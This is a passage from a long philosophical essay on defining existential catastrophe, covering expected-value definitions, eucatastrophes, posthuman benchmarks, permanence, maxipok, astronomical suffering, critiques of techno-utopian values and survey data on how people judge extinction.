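The remaining option is to measure potential as the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this option because many existential catastrophes consist of people behaving badly. A dictatorship would do little damage to potential under this measure, which assumes that everyone, presumably including the dictator, will act for the best from now on.

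This objection is strong if "humanity" includes the dictator. It is weaker if we ask only what the dictator's subjects could achieve, because a secure regime would leave them able to achieve very little. This reading also keeps potential distinct from expected value. If the people of the fair society keep deciding against technological progress, they could still achieve whatever a different choice would allow. But once they are nearly certain to keep refusing, the achievements that progress would make possible add little to the expected value of their future. Anyone who values potential because it means having options should hesitate before equating it with expected value.

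Greaves concludes that it is less confusing to drop the word from the official definition. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with extinction as the baseline and imaging on evidential probabilities. (She adds "permanent" to exclude a loss that is enormous but short-lived.)

### Existential hope

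If humanity escapes from the regime, expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one an existential hope. They think the origin of life on Earth was a eucatastrophe, and that the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others. More generally, getting past any "great filter", a step that life is unlikely to survive or complete, makes the future much more promising. Greaves lists human enhancement, the settlement of space and friendly advanced AI among possible future examples.

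The idea also helps to describe narrow escapes. Commenters on the 2015 announcement discussed the prehistoric Toba eruption, and one said that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived it. If a well-informed observer at the time would have thought extinction very likely, the eruption was an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition, even though most of the future's value doesn't seem to have been lost, since we are here. Humanity's recovery was then a eucatastrophe that cancelled the catastrophe.

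Greaves uses a simple model to show how closely the two ideas are related. Let S be some outcome that makes the future much better. In the table, the future is worth 100 with S, 10 without it, and 0 if humanity goes extinct.

| Chance of S beforehand | Expected value beforehand | If S happens | If S fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | Gain of 89.1 | Loss of 0.9 |
| 50% | 55 | Gain of 45 | Loss of 45 |
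| 99% | 99.1 | Gain of 0.9 | Loss of 89.1 |

Achieving S is a eucatastrophe if S was unlikely, and missing it is a catastrophe if S was almost certain. An outcome that everyone expected is neither. Between these extremes, making S more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. The exception is a failure that isn't an event, such as never settling space.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless distinguish people who try to avert particular threats from people who prepare the world for whatever may come, and say that only the second group is seeking to increase existential hope. Greaves finds the connection between such preparation and existential hope obscure, because what may come could well be further dangers. The announcement shows how hard the distinction is to apply. It gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of an organisation that reduces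 existential risk, then adds that if the institute aims to build a safe AI, it is also seeking to increase existential hope.

### The posthuman future inside the formula

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition measures loss against the most optimistic future we could reach. Their own definition measures it against the value we can now expect the future to have. That still requires judging how good particular futures would be, because the expected value is an average over possible futures.

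Suppose humanity has three possible futures: extinction, with a probability of 10 per cent and a value of 0; a good future on Earth, with a probability of 89 per cent and a value of 1; and a posthuman future among the stars, with a probability of 1 per cent and a value of 1,000,000. The expected value is 0.89 + 10,000 = 10,000.89. If some event rules out the posthuman future, so that humanity stays on Earth in those cases too, the expected value falls to 0.90. The event kills nobody and leaves the chance of extinction unchanged, but it removes more than 99.9 per cent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe for any reasonable choice of α.

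Someone else might think the posthuman future would be exactly as good as the one on Earth. For this person, expected value is 0.90 both before and after the event, so nothing has been lost. The two people agree about every probability and use the same definition. The table shows the results for these and some intermediate views.

| Value of the posthuman future (Earth = 1) | Expected value before | Expected value after | Share lost |
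|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | About 1% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 0.90 | About 52% |
| 1,000 | 10.89 | 0.90 | About 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000.89 | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |

If α is 50 per cent, the event counts as an existential catastrophe only for people who think the posthuman future would be more than 91 times as good as the future on Earth. If α is 90 per cent, they must think it would be more than 811 times as good. For someone who thinks the posthuman future would be worse than staying on Earth, the event is an improvement.

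The high valuation also means that even an event that makes extinction almost certain can fall far short of an existential catastrophe. An event might leave the posthuman future as likely as before but kill everyone in all the cases where humanity would have stayed on Earth, raising the probability of extinction from 10 to 99 per cent. If the posthuman future is worth a million, expected value drops only from 10,000.89 to 10,000, less than a hundredth of one per cent. If the two futures are equally good, the same event destroys almost 99 per cent of expected value.

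A commenter on the 2015 announcement raised a related worry. If most of the expected value comes from a small chance of something enormous, any event that removes that chance destroys most of the expected value, and the commenter was not sure that such an event should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had exactly this in mind, because we have a small chance of settling the galaxy and beyond, and we normally want the term to cover getting stuck short of that, even if billions of people live good lives. This is a fair account of Bostrom's view, and it confirms that the benchmark future is still part of the definition, as the outcome that contributes most to the expected value.

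Using expected value makes the benchmark less demanding in one respect, because an unlikely future adds little to it. If the chance of the posthuman future had been one in ten million from the start, that future would have contributed only 0.1 to a total expected value of about 1, and losing it would not have been an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, never reaching technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, however small the chance of reaching it was.

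Changing the threshold doesn't remove the benchmark either. In the thread that Linch started, William Kiely objects to saying that an existential catastrophe has occurred in a universe full of wonderful lives merely because the universe could have been better. He proposes a fixed threshold instead of a percentage of the best possible future. As an example, he assigns 10⁹ units to one year of the conscious experience of the billion happiest people of 2020, and sets the threshold for an "astronomically good" future at 10³⁰ units. Eight billion people living that well on Earth for a billion years would produce 8 × 10¹⁸ units, about a hundred-billionth of the threshold. His proposal is more lenient than a percentage towards imperfect galactic civilisations, but not towards civilisations that remain on Earth.

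A limit on how good the world can get would make more difference. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, living on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, with war and environmental destruction ended. Most of us would presumably think this has a good share of the value of the best possible future. We would not swap it for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. Yet if that better future were a million times as good as the utopia, the gamble would have a thousand times the utopia's expected value.

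One can avoid this result by assuming that value always rises with everyone's total well-being but never passes a ceiling. If the utopia is already near the ceiling, a much larger civilisation can't be much better. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the value of what we do would then depend on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there is a vast amount, everything humanity could add is small by comparison, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to well-being. A future with a million times as much well-being could then be worth nearly a million times as much.

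If value has no ceiling, expected value may be infinite or undefined. *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post by a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that "most" of it then has no meaning. For instance, reducing the chance of infinite value from 50 per cent to 1 per cent leaves expected value infinite. The post suggests comparing whole distributions instead. An event makes things worse if it leaves us no more likely to reach any level of value and less likely to reach at least one. This test can identify a loss without a finite expected value, but the definition also requires that the loss be a large fraction, which the test doesn't show.

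### "Whatever it is we care about"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", just as Bostrom wrote of "desirable" development. When a commenter complained that their definition seemed to rely on something close to utilitarianism, the reply was that what counts as an existential catastrophe should depend on one's moral framework, but that the definition isn't tied to any particular one. In the thread started by Linch, Michael Aird similarly describes Ord's later definition as containing a "pointer" to whatever moral theories we find plausible, without building in a conclusion about, say, a future in which we stay on Earth forever.

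This answers the charge that the definition assumes total utilitarianism, because people who care about justice, knowledge or the survival of their traditions can include those in V. It also helps with another commenter's objection that, for Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. On Greaves's account it would not be, because the proof would not destroy an afterlife that had never existed.

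But this reply means that the definition accepts any values, so it can't be used to argue for particular ones. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that the usual concept counts it as a catastrophe if a civilisation lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. The same would apply even if everyone had adopted an ethical view that did not add up well-being across all possible people, and so might see no reason to spread through space. Arepo strongly favours adding up well-being but still thinks the terminology prejudges the question. If value is whatever we care about, Cotton-Barratt and Ord can say that staying on Earth is a catastrophe only for those who do add up well-being, but they can't then use the definition to persuade anyone else that it would be one.

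The word "we" also causes trouble, because people disagree and many are unsure what they care about. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the posthuman and Earth-bound futures are equally good, and gives 1 per cent to the view that the posthuman future is a million times better. If the Earth-bound future is worth 1 on both views, the posthuman future is worth about 10,001 on average, and ruling it out destroys about 99.99 per cent of expected value. Almost all of that loss comes from a view this person thinks is almost certainly wrong. If the posthuman future instead has the same value on both views and the Earth-bound future's value differs, the loss is about 1 per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that philosophers have not agreed on how to compare value between moral theories, or on whether such comparisons mean anything.

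Some moral outlooks also cannot provide the numbers, because the inequality requires knowing how large one difference in value is compared with another. Someone who thinks that ending the human species and ending its expansion are different kinds of loss, with no common scale, could rank some futures but could not say what fraction had been lost.

A purely descriptive definition would avoid these difficulties, but people with different values would still disagree. Greaves notes that they would agree on which events are existential catastrophes but not on how bad those events are. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither definition is clearly better for discussion. But the evaluative one makes the disagreement easier to miss, because two governments could both promise to prevent existential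 catastrophes and still disagree about whether a permanent ban on posthuman technology would be one.

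## Permanence, and futures that are neither lost nor excellent

### A catastrophe that ends

Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her definition because of a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In this case, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than we would expect to live in all the centuries after 2200, and every one of them is tortured for life. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

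If the future would otherwise have been worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, the sadist destroys as much value as immediate extinction would. Without a permanence requirement, this counts as an existential catastrophe, even though people in 2200 still have almost all of humanity's future ahead of them.

Greaves's reason for excluding the case is practical. The dangers that worry researchers, such as extinction or a lasting tyranny, reduce well-being across the whole of the future rather than causing a brief but enormous dip. A narrower definition keeps attention on those dangers, but it is more complicated and covers less. This reasoning does not imply that the torture would matter less than extinction.

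In one sense, every loss is permanent, since it will still be true in the year 3000 that the sadist destroyed most of the value that the future had in the 2020s. Greaves therefore asks whether, at every later date, a large fraction of the value still to come is missing. This is true after extinction, but after the sadist's crime it is true only until 2200.

Arepo doubts that permanence is a useful category. Ord writes that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to slide into collapse or extinction than to fulfil its potential. Arepo infers that nearly all the loss comes from dying out much sooner than a spacefaring civilisation would, so we could class such dystopias as causes of premature extinction. This makes sense for someone who counts lives on Bostrom's scale, where a few thousand bad years barely change the total. Arepo accepts that this classification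 would not cover a tyranny that ruled the universe until its heat death.

### Recovery from collapse

The permanence requirement matters most for the collapse of civilisation. A nuclear war, for example, might leave the survivors farming by hand. Suppose the future would be worth as much as before the war if they rebuilt, and almost nothing if they never did. A 60 per cent chance of never rebuilding would then reduce its expected value by about 60 per cent. The war would be an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires a loss of more than 50 per cent of expected value, but not under one that requires more than 90 per cent.

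*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites work by Luisa Rodriguez for the view that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Arepo points out that Rodriguez sometimes uses "recovery" to mean regaining today's technology and sometimes to mean regaining industry. Other writers mean regaining a space programme that could lead to settlement. Arepo thinks longtermists should ask how likely the survivors' civilisation would be to reach the stars, allowing for further collapses on the way, perhaps many.

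The choice of meaning can change the answer greatly. Suppose humanity now has a 50 per cent chance of settling space. After a collapse, the survivors have a 95 per cent chance of restoring industry but, with the easiest fuels gone, only a 20 per cent chance of then settling space. Their overall chance of settling space is therefore 19 per cent. Someone who values only the settlement of space has lost 62 per cent of expected value, while someone content with a good industrial society on Earth has lost about 5 per cent.

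Whether a catastrophe passes the threshold is also a poor guide to which risk to work on first. A war that has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and would leave a 20 per cent chance of no recovery, lowers the future's expected value by 1 per cent. An asteroid with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone lowers it by 0.1 per cent. Under either threshold, only the asteroid strike would be an existential catastrophe, but eliminating the risk of war would be worth ten times as much.

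### Thresholds that nobody has set

Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions don't say how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, or how probable an event must be before it counts as an existential risk. They conclude that the definitions are unfit for rigorous, replicable risk assessment. Greaves, who is not responding to them, thinks it is good that her threshold is as vague as the concept.

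Her reply works for philosophical discussion, where the clearest cases qualify on any reasonable threshold, but it doesn't help two risk assessors who need to reach the same verdict. They could agree on a threshold of 50 per cent, but Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities. They note that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and that whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history. If one assessor puts the chance of no recovery from a war at 40 per cent and the other puts it at 60, they will classify the war differently, and neither will have much evidence to persuade the other.

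### Surviving and flourishing

A threshold also hides differences among the futures that pass it. If a catastrophe has to destroy at least 90 per cent of the achievable value, futures that realise 15 per cent and 95 per cent of it both count as avoiding catastrophe.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways to improve the future: avoiding outcomes of roughly zero value, and making good outcomes better. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary from Forethought, the research group that published the series, calls these Surviving and Flourishing. It calculates the value of the future as our chance of Surviving times how good the future would be if we did. Surviving here means avoiding a future of roughly zero value, so humanity would not have Survived if a superintelligence with worthless aims disempowered people but kept them alive.

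The case for Flourishing is that it may have more room for improvement than Surviving. Forethought cites estimates of 1 and 4 per cent for the risk of extinction, and Ord's estimate of 16 per cent for all existential risk this century. MacAskill thinks that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If the chance of Surviving is 80 per cent and the future would then be worth 10 per cent of the best one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of the future if we survive would raise it to 16 per cent.

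One reason to expect so low a figure is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, an idea MacAskill (2025) discusses in *Better Futures*. If there are five factors and each reaches half its best level, the result is about 3 per cent of the best possible value. But a contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. That world would count as an existential catastrophe under any definition based on a fraction of the best future.

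The comparison also leaves out how hard each improvement would be. MacAskill thinks work on Flourishing is probably less tractable than work on Surviving, but he gives them roughly similar priority because he considers the problem of Flourishing larger and more neglected. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says that the case for this work depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and that nobody has vetted its suggestions deeply.

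*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Seth Baum and colleagues, 2019) instead sorts futures by what happens in them, and describes four kinds of trajectory. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical new technology sends it in a different direction, and on an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth. These trajectories can follow one another, and none is good or bad by definition. A free galactic civilisation and a galactic tyranny are both on astronomical trajectories, although Bostrom would call only the tyranny an existential catastrophe. The fair society that stays at today's technology is on a status quo trajectory, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether it has failed.

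### Are most futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that it would be enough to follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, if possible futures clustered around two values, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we did could move them outside these clusters. They call this assumption Dichotomy. If it were true, all we could usefully do would be to make the high cluster more likely. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

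One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach a near-best future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good but not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. A subtler version is that people's selfish wants are limited, so very rich people might spend nearly everything on moral aims. But some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, may have no limit, and moral aims can be mistaken. For example, people might spend all the extra wealth on temples to a favoured god.

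Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling low enough that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. The ceiling would also have to be high enough that we are not already near it, or surviving would gain us little.

The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against this view, MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Anyone who prefers the guarantee presumably doesn't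 think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we have now. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic on the question, partly because we did not evolve to feel as much joy as possible.

Even if the best use of resources were that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. If those who used resources in the best way controlled 30 per cent of them, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its potential value, and the share could be any other size. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, replies that dividing space among vast numbers of groups would support Dichotomy. Good and bad territories would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would be about equally good. That follows if the groups' values vary independently. But if the settlers all came from a few societies on Earth, a change in those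 societies' values could affect the average everywhere.

### A safer future that is worse

Suppose terrorists could soon use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. MacAskill and Assadi use this case to show that maxipok can recommend the worse option. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

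Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for acting. If the government raises P from 99% to 100% but lowers K from 100 to 95, the change in expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Maxipok counts only the first term, a gain of 1, and so favours the government. Setting it up would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

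MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists should instead tackle "grand challenges", defined as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the division of space. People could delay these decisions, for instance through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or try to improve the outcome.

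This advice assumes that the effects would last. A sceptic might say that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support maximising the chance of survival, which is a narrower goal than maxipok. They also think lasting effects are plausible, because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking their goals against backups. A commenter doubts this, arguing that even an AI system with fixed values would keep learning, and that what it learned might change the meaning of the concepts used to express those values.

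Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample can't refute it, and critics need to show that people would usually do better by following some other rule. This is a fair point about Bostrom, although Arepo thinks longtermists have since treated maxipok almost as a principle without defending the change. The same commenter suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* ways of locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10 per cent as good. Those would already be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to avoid them. Whether maxipok is a good guide then depends on how common milder cases like the world government are, and neither side has much evidence about that.

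Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. According to one reply, China, Russia and the United States could all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. In practice, work to reduce existential risk overlaps with work to improve the future if we survive. Cotton-Barratt wrote in a 2025 *Discussion Thread* that reducing existential risk from AI is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die.

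### Astronomical suffering

The formula above assigns a value of zero to every existential catastrophe, which is reasonable for painless extinction but not for a future full of misery. Researchers use "s-risk" (suffering risk) to mean the chance of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than history has contained. Grey and Segerie give the example of trillions of artificial minds forced to work in terrible conditions. Another is a civilisation that simulates evolution in such detail that the simulated animals really suffer.

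Under a definition based on lost potential, a future of mass torture can count as a total loss, but so can extinction. Maxipok also treats the two alike. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a future of mass torture −1,000. One plan carries an 11 per cent risk of extinction, another carries a 10 per cent risk of mass torture, and both otherwise lead to a good future. Maxipok favours the second plan because it is less likely to end in catastrophe, although its expected value is −10 and that of the first is 89. Expected value ranks the plans correctly if we consider how bad each outcome is, rather than only whether it counts as a catastrophe.

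MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness has no lower limit, even if goodness has an upper one. They imagine a hell that uses all the resources of the solar system. We could let it come about, or build a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad, building the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. They give the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which is correct only for the chance of the larger hell. On such a view, even a tiny chance of a hell that filled the reachable universe could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, in which case following maxipok would make things worse.

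A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the far future would contain many lives of this kind, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering inflicted as a threat. But the simulated animals might not understand that they could end their lives, and the enslaved minds might have no way to do so.

Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class of existential risks. This fits the worst cases, but some outcomes are only one or the other.

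| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction next year | Yes | No |
| A permanent galactic regime that tortures nearly everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A flourishing galaxy that also contains trillions of suffering minds | No, if the good far outweighs the suffering | Yes |
| Greaves's sadist | Only without a permanence requirement | Yes |

The third row depends on how much weight suffering should have relative to happiness. Arepo notes that on an extreme enough view, even a universe of happy people who occasionally felt a moment's sadness for their ancestors would count as a suffering catastrophe. He recommends that people who use the term say how much weight they give suffering, or name the outcome they fear, such as the systematic oppression of animals.

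## Whose values the benchmark expresses

How much suffering should count against happiness is a moral question, and so is whether a world without posthumans has lost anything. In *Democratising Risk*, posted online in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers who study existential risk have based their answers on a combination of views that few people hold, while claiming to speak for humanity.

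### The techno-utopian approach

They call this combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanism describes the beings who might live in the best futures, with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarianism adds those lives up, so that a future with more of them is better. Under strong longtermism, that total should guide what we do now. Together, the three views imply an overwhelming duty to secure the value that a technologically advanced future could hold, including through exceptional measures.

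A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. A total utilitarian who doubts that computers could be conscious might still want ordinary people to fill the galaxy. A transhumanist might hope to live for a thousand years but care little about anyone born a million years from now. Both could object to the fair society that stays at today's technology for a billion years, the utilitarian because it contains too few people and the transhumanist because nobody in it can become posthuman. So a person can reach Bostrom's verdict on that society without accepting all of these views.

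Cremer and Kemp allow for such differences. They describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real cases match only in part, and compare it to capitalism, which takes a different form in each country. They say their criticisms apply to a publication only to the extent that it relies on the part they are criticising. This is fair, but it means readers have to check each text separately. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, for instance, mentions neither posthumans nor total well-being.

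Cremer and Kemp point to citation counts to show that the approach shaped the field. In May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, against 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that offered a different way of analysing catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's first paper had a sixteen-year head start. Citations also don't show agreement, since critics cite the papers too. Cremer and Kemp also report that the few alternative frameworks don't include a different definition of existential risk. This is stronger evidence, because researchers who wanted a definition had little choice but to use one of Bostrom's or a similar one.

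They also find much of the approach in the field's best-known popular books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes a similar approach in his essay series "Most important century". By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, although not all of the AI work concerned existential risk.

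The 2024 version, a book chapter, keeps the argument almost word for word, including the citation count from 2021. The main change is an opening list of "Highlights", which are blunter than the text that follows. In one, Cremer and Kemp write that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". In the body, they still grant that the definitions by Ord and by Cotton-Barratt and Ord are at least in theory more neutral than Bostrom's. In another highlight, they warn that the field might recommend responses that do more harm than good, and they call this danger an existential risk in its own right.

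### The movements behind the ideas

While Cremer and Kemp write mainly about texts, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a broader claim about a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the belief that a technological singularity is coming and that we should work towards a good one), cosmism (which looks forward to humanity spreading through space), rationalism (here, an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

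In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal of AI research. They argue that these movements overlap, share founders and grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also argue that talk of extinction and utopia helps people justify building inherently unsafe systems. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

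Several writers have replied that the label groups together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and points out that an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argue that some of the philosophies in the group contradict one another. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the term "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether a term is polemical depends on who is judging.

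Brennan's objection is a good reason not to infer someone's values from the movement they belong to. It is weaker against the historical claim, because movements that disagree today can still have common origins. But those origins are weak evidence about whether a definition is right. Even if transhumanism grew out of eugenics, Bostrom's benchmark might be right, and its defenders could have better reasons for it than its originators had.

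The history does give us a reason to examine closely the assumption that some ways of living are worth more than others. Eugenicists ranked human lives, and transhumanists rank possible posthuman lives above present ones. Someone can make that comparison and still insist that people choose enhancement for themselves. The comparison becomes more worrying when people use a benchmark built on it to help decide what governments should prevent.

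### Why it might matter that a view is rare

Cremer and Kemp say that a view's unpopularity doesn't make it false. They argue from moral uncertainty. Because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, a field that relies on a single unusual outlook takes a large risk, and people who never accepted that outlook would share the consequences. They want researchers to find out what the public thinks about extinction and the far future, and to have strong arguments whenever they set the public's intuitions aside.

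Cremer and Kemp also make a political argument, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. They answer the objection that scholars of existential risk only write papers, and so lack such power, by citing a report by the UN Secretary-General that mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson's reference to Ord's work while he was prime minister, and a think tank that has passed the field's advice to the British government.

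By that definition, however, the epidemiologists who advise governments are an elite too, and few people would replace them with a random sample of the public. When they estimate how many lives a vaccine would save, they are serving an aim that nearly everyone shares. But someone who tells a government that a happy and lasting society would be a catastrophe is asking it to accept a new aim, and expertise about asteroids or viruses doesn't give anyone special authority to do that.

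Two older surveys support the claim that the approach is unusual, though neither tests it directly. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. Cremer and Kemp infer that even fewer are utilitarians, and fewer still total utilitarians. This is probably right, but total utilitarianism makes claims about both which outcomes are best and what we ought to do, and measuring lost value requires only the first. A philosopher could believe that a future with more happy people is better, but that we must not break promises or violate rights to bring it about. That philosopher would not be a consequentialist but could still accept Bostrom's benchmark.

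The other survey collected 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007. Ninety per cent of the respondents were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. The survey doesn't show how many people outside the association would welcome a much longer life or a better memory, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider population would respond to transhumanist ideas.

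### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public more directly about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

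Anyone who counts only deaths should find the step from nobody dying to 80 per cent dying greater than the step from 80 per cent to everyone. Parfit thought the second step was greater, because only extinction takes away the whole future. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned most participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced the people with zebras, and in another the people were sterilized instead of killed. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression unless everybody died. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people recruited through effective altruism and existential risk groups who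 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
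| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants, the American sample 855, the student sample 196, and the committed group 71. In the public and student samples, the differences between the plain version and the others were all statistically significant, except for sterilisation in the United States.

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. The gap is still very large if we include everyone in the British groups, as 19 per cent of those who saw the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw the utopia version.

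Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. They suggest that people who reflected more carefully might agree with Parfit more often. In both public samples, participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is suggestive evidence, but participants who are reminded of the long-term consequences may also infer that the researchers think them important.

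It is also hard to say how much of the last jump is due to the quality of the future. The utopia version guarantees that humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe, while the reminder says only that recovery is possible. The utopia version also says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which neither the plain version nor the reminder mentions. Some participants may have been responding to these differences as much as to the promised happiness.

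The result still supports part of what Bostrom and Ord believe, since many people think extinction is worse when it prevents a better future. But the utopia in the survey is a world where people are "much happier than they are today". It contains no posthumans or uploaded minds and does not require settling other planets. Participants compared reaching this world with extinction. They did not say how bad it would be to survive and live well without ever reaching it, and that judgement separates Bostrom's benchmark from concern about extinction alone.

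A similar question could test that by having people compare a posthuman civilisation spread across the stars, the fair society on Earth, and extinction next year, but none of these surveys included one.

### Adding happy people

Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). The average answer was 4.45, just above the midpoint. Answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.73), so the average reflects disagreement as well as indifference. People who thought a new happy person improves the world were a little more likely to find extinction bad.

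Cremer and Kemp report that Caviola and colleagues (2022) found support for adding people in some contexts but not in others. This pattern doesn't fit neatly with either total utilitarianism or a person-affecting view. For example, someone might think that adding a happy person improves a nearly empty world but not a world of ten billion. A total utilitarian would value the two additions equally if they had the same effects on everyone else.

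The same 183 Americans expected that, if humanity survived, the future would be roughly as good as the present, giving it an average rating of 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good". Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. Without prompting, then, most people seem to compare extinction with a future much like the present.

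### Priorities in the United States and China

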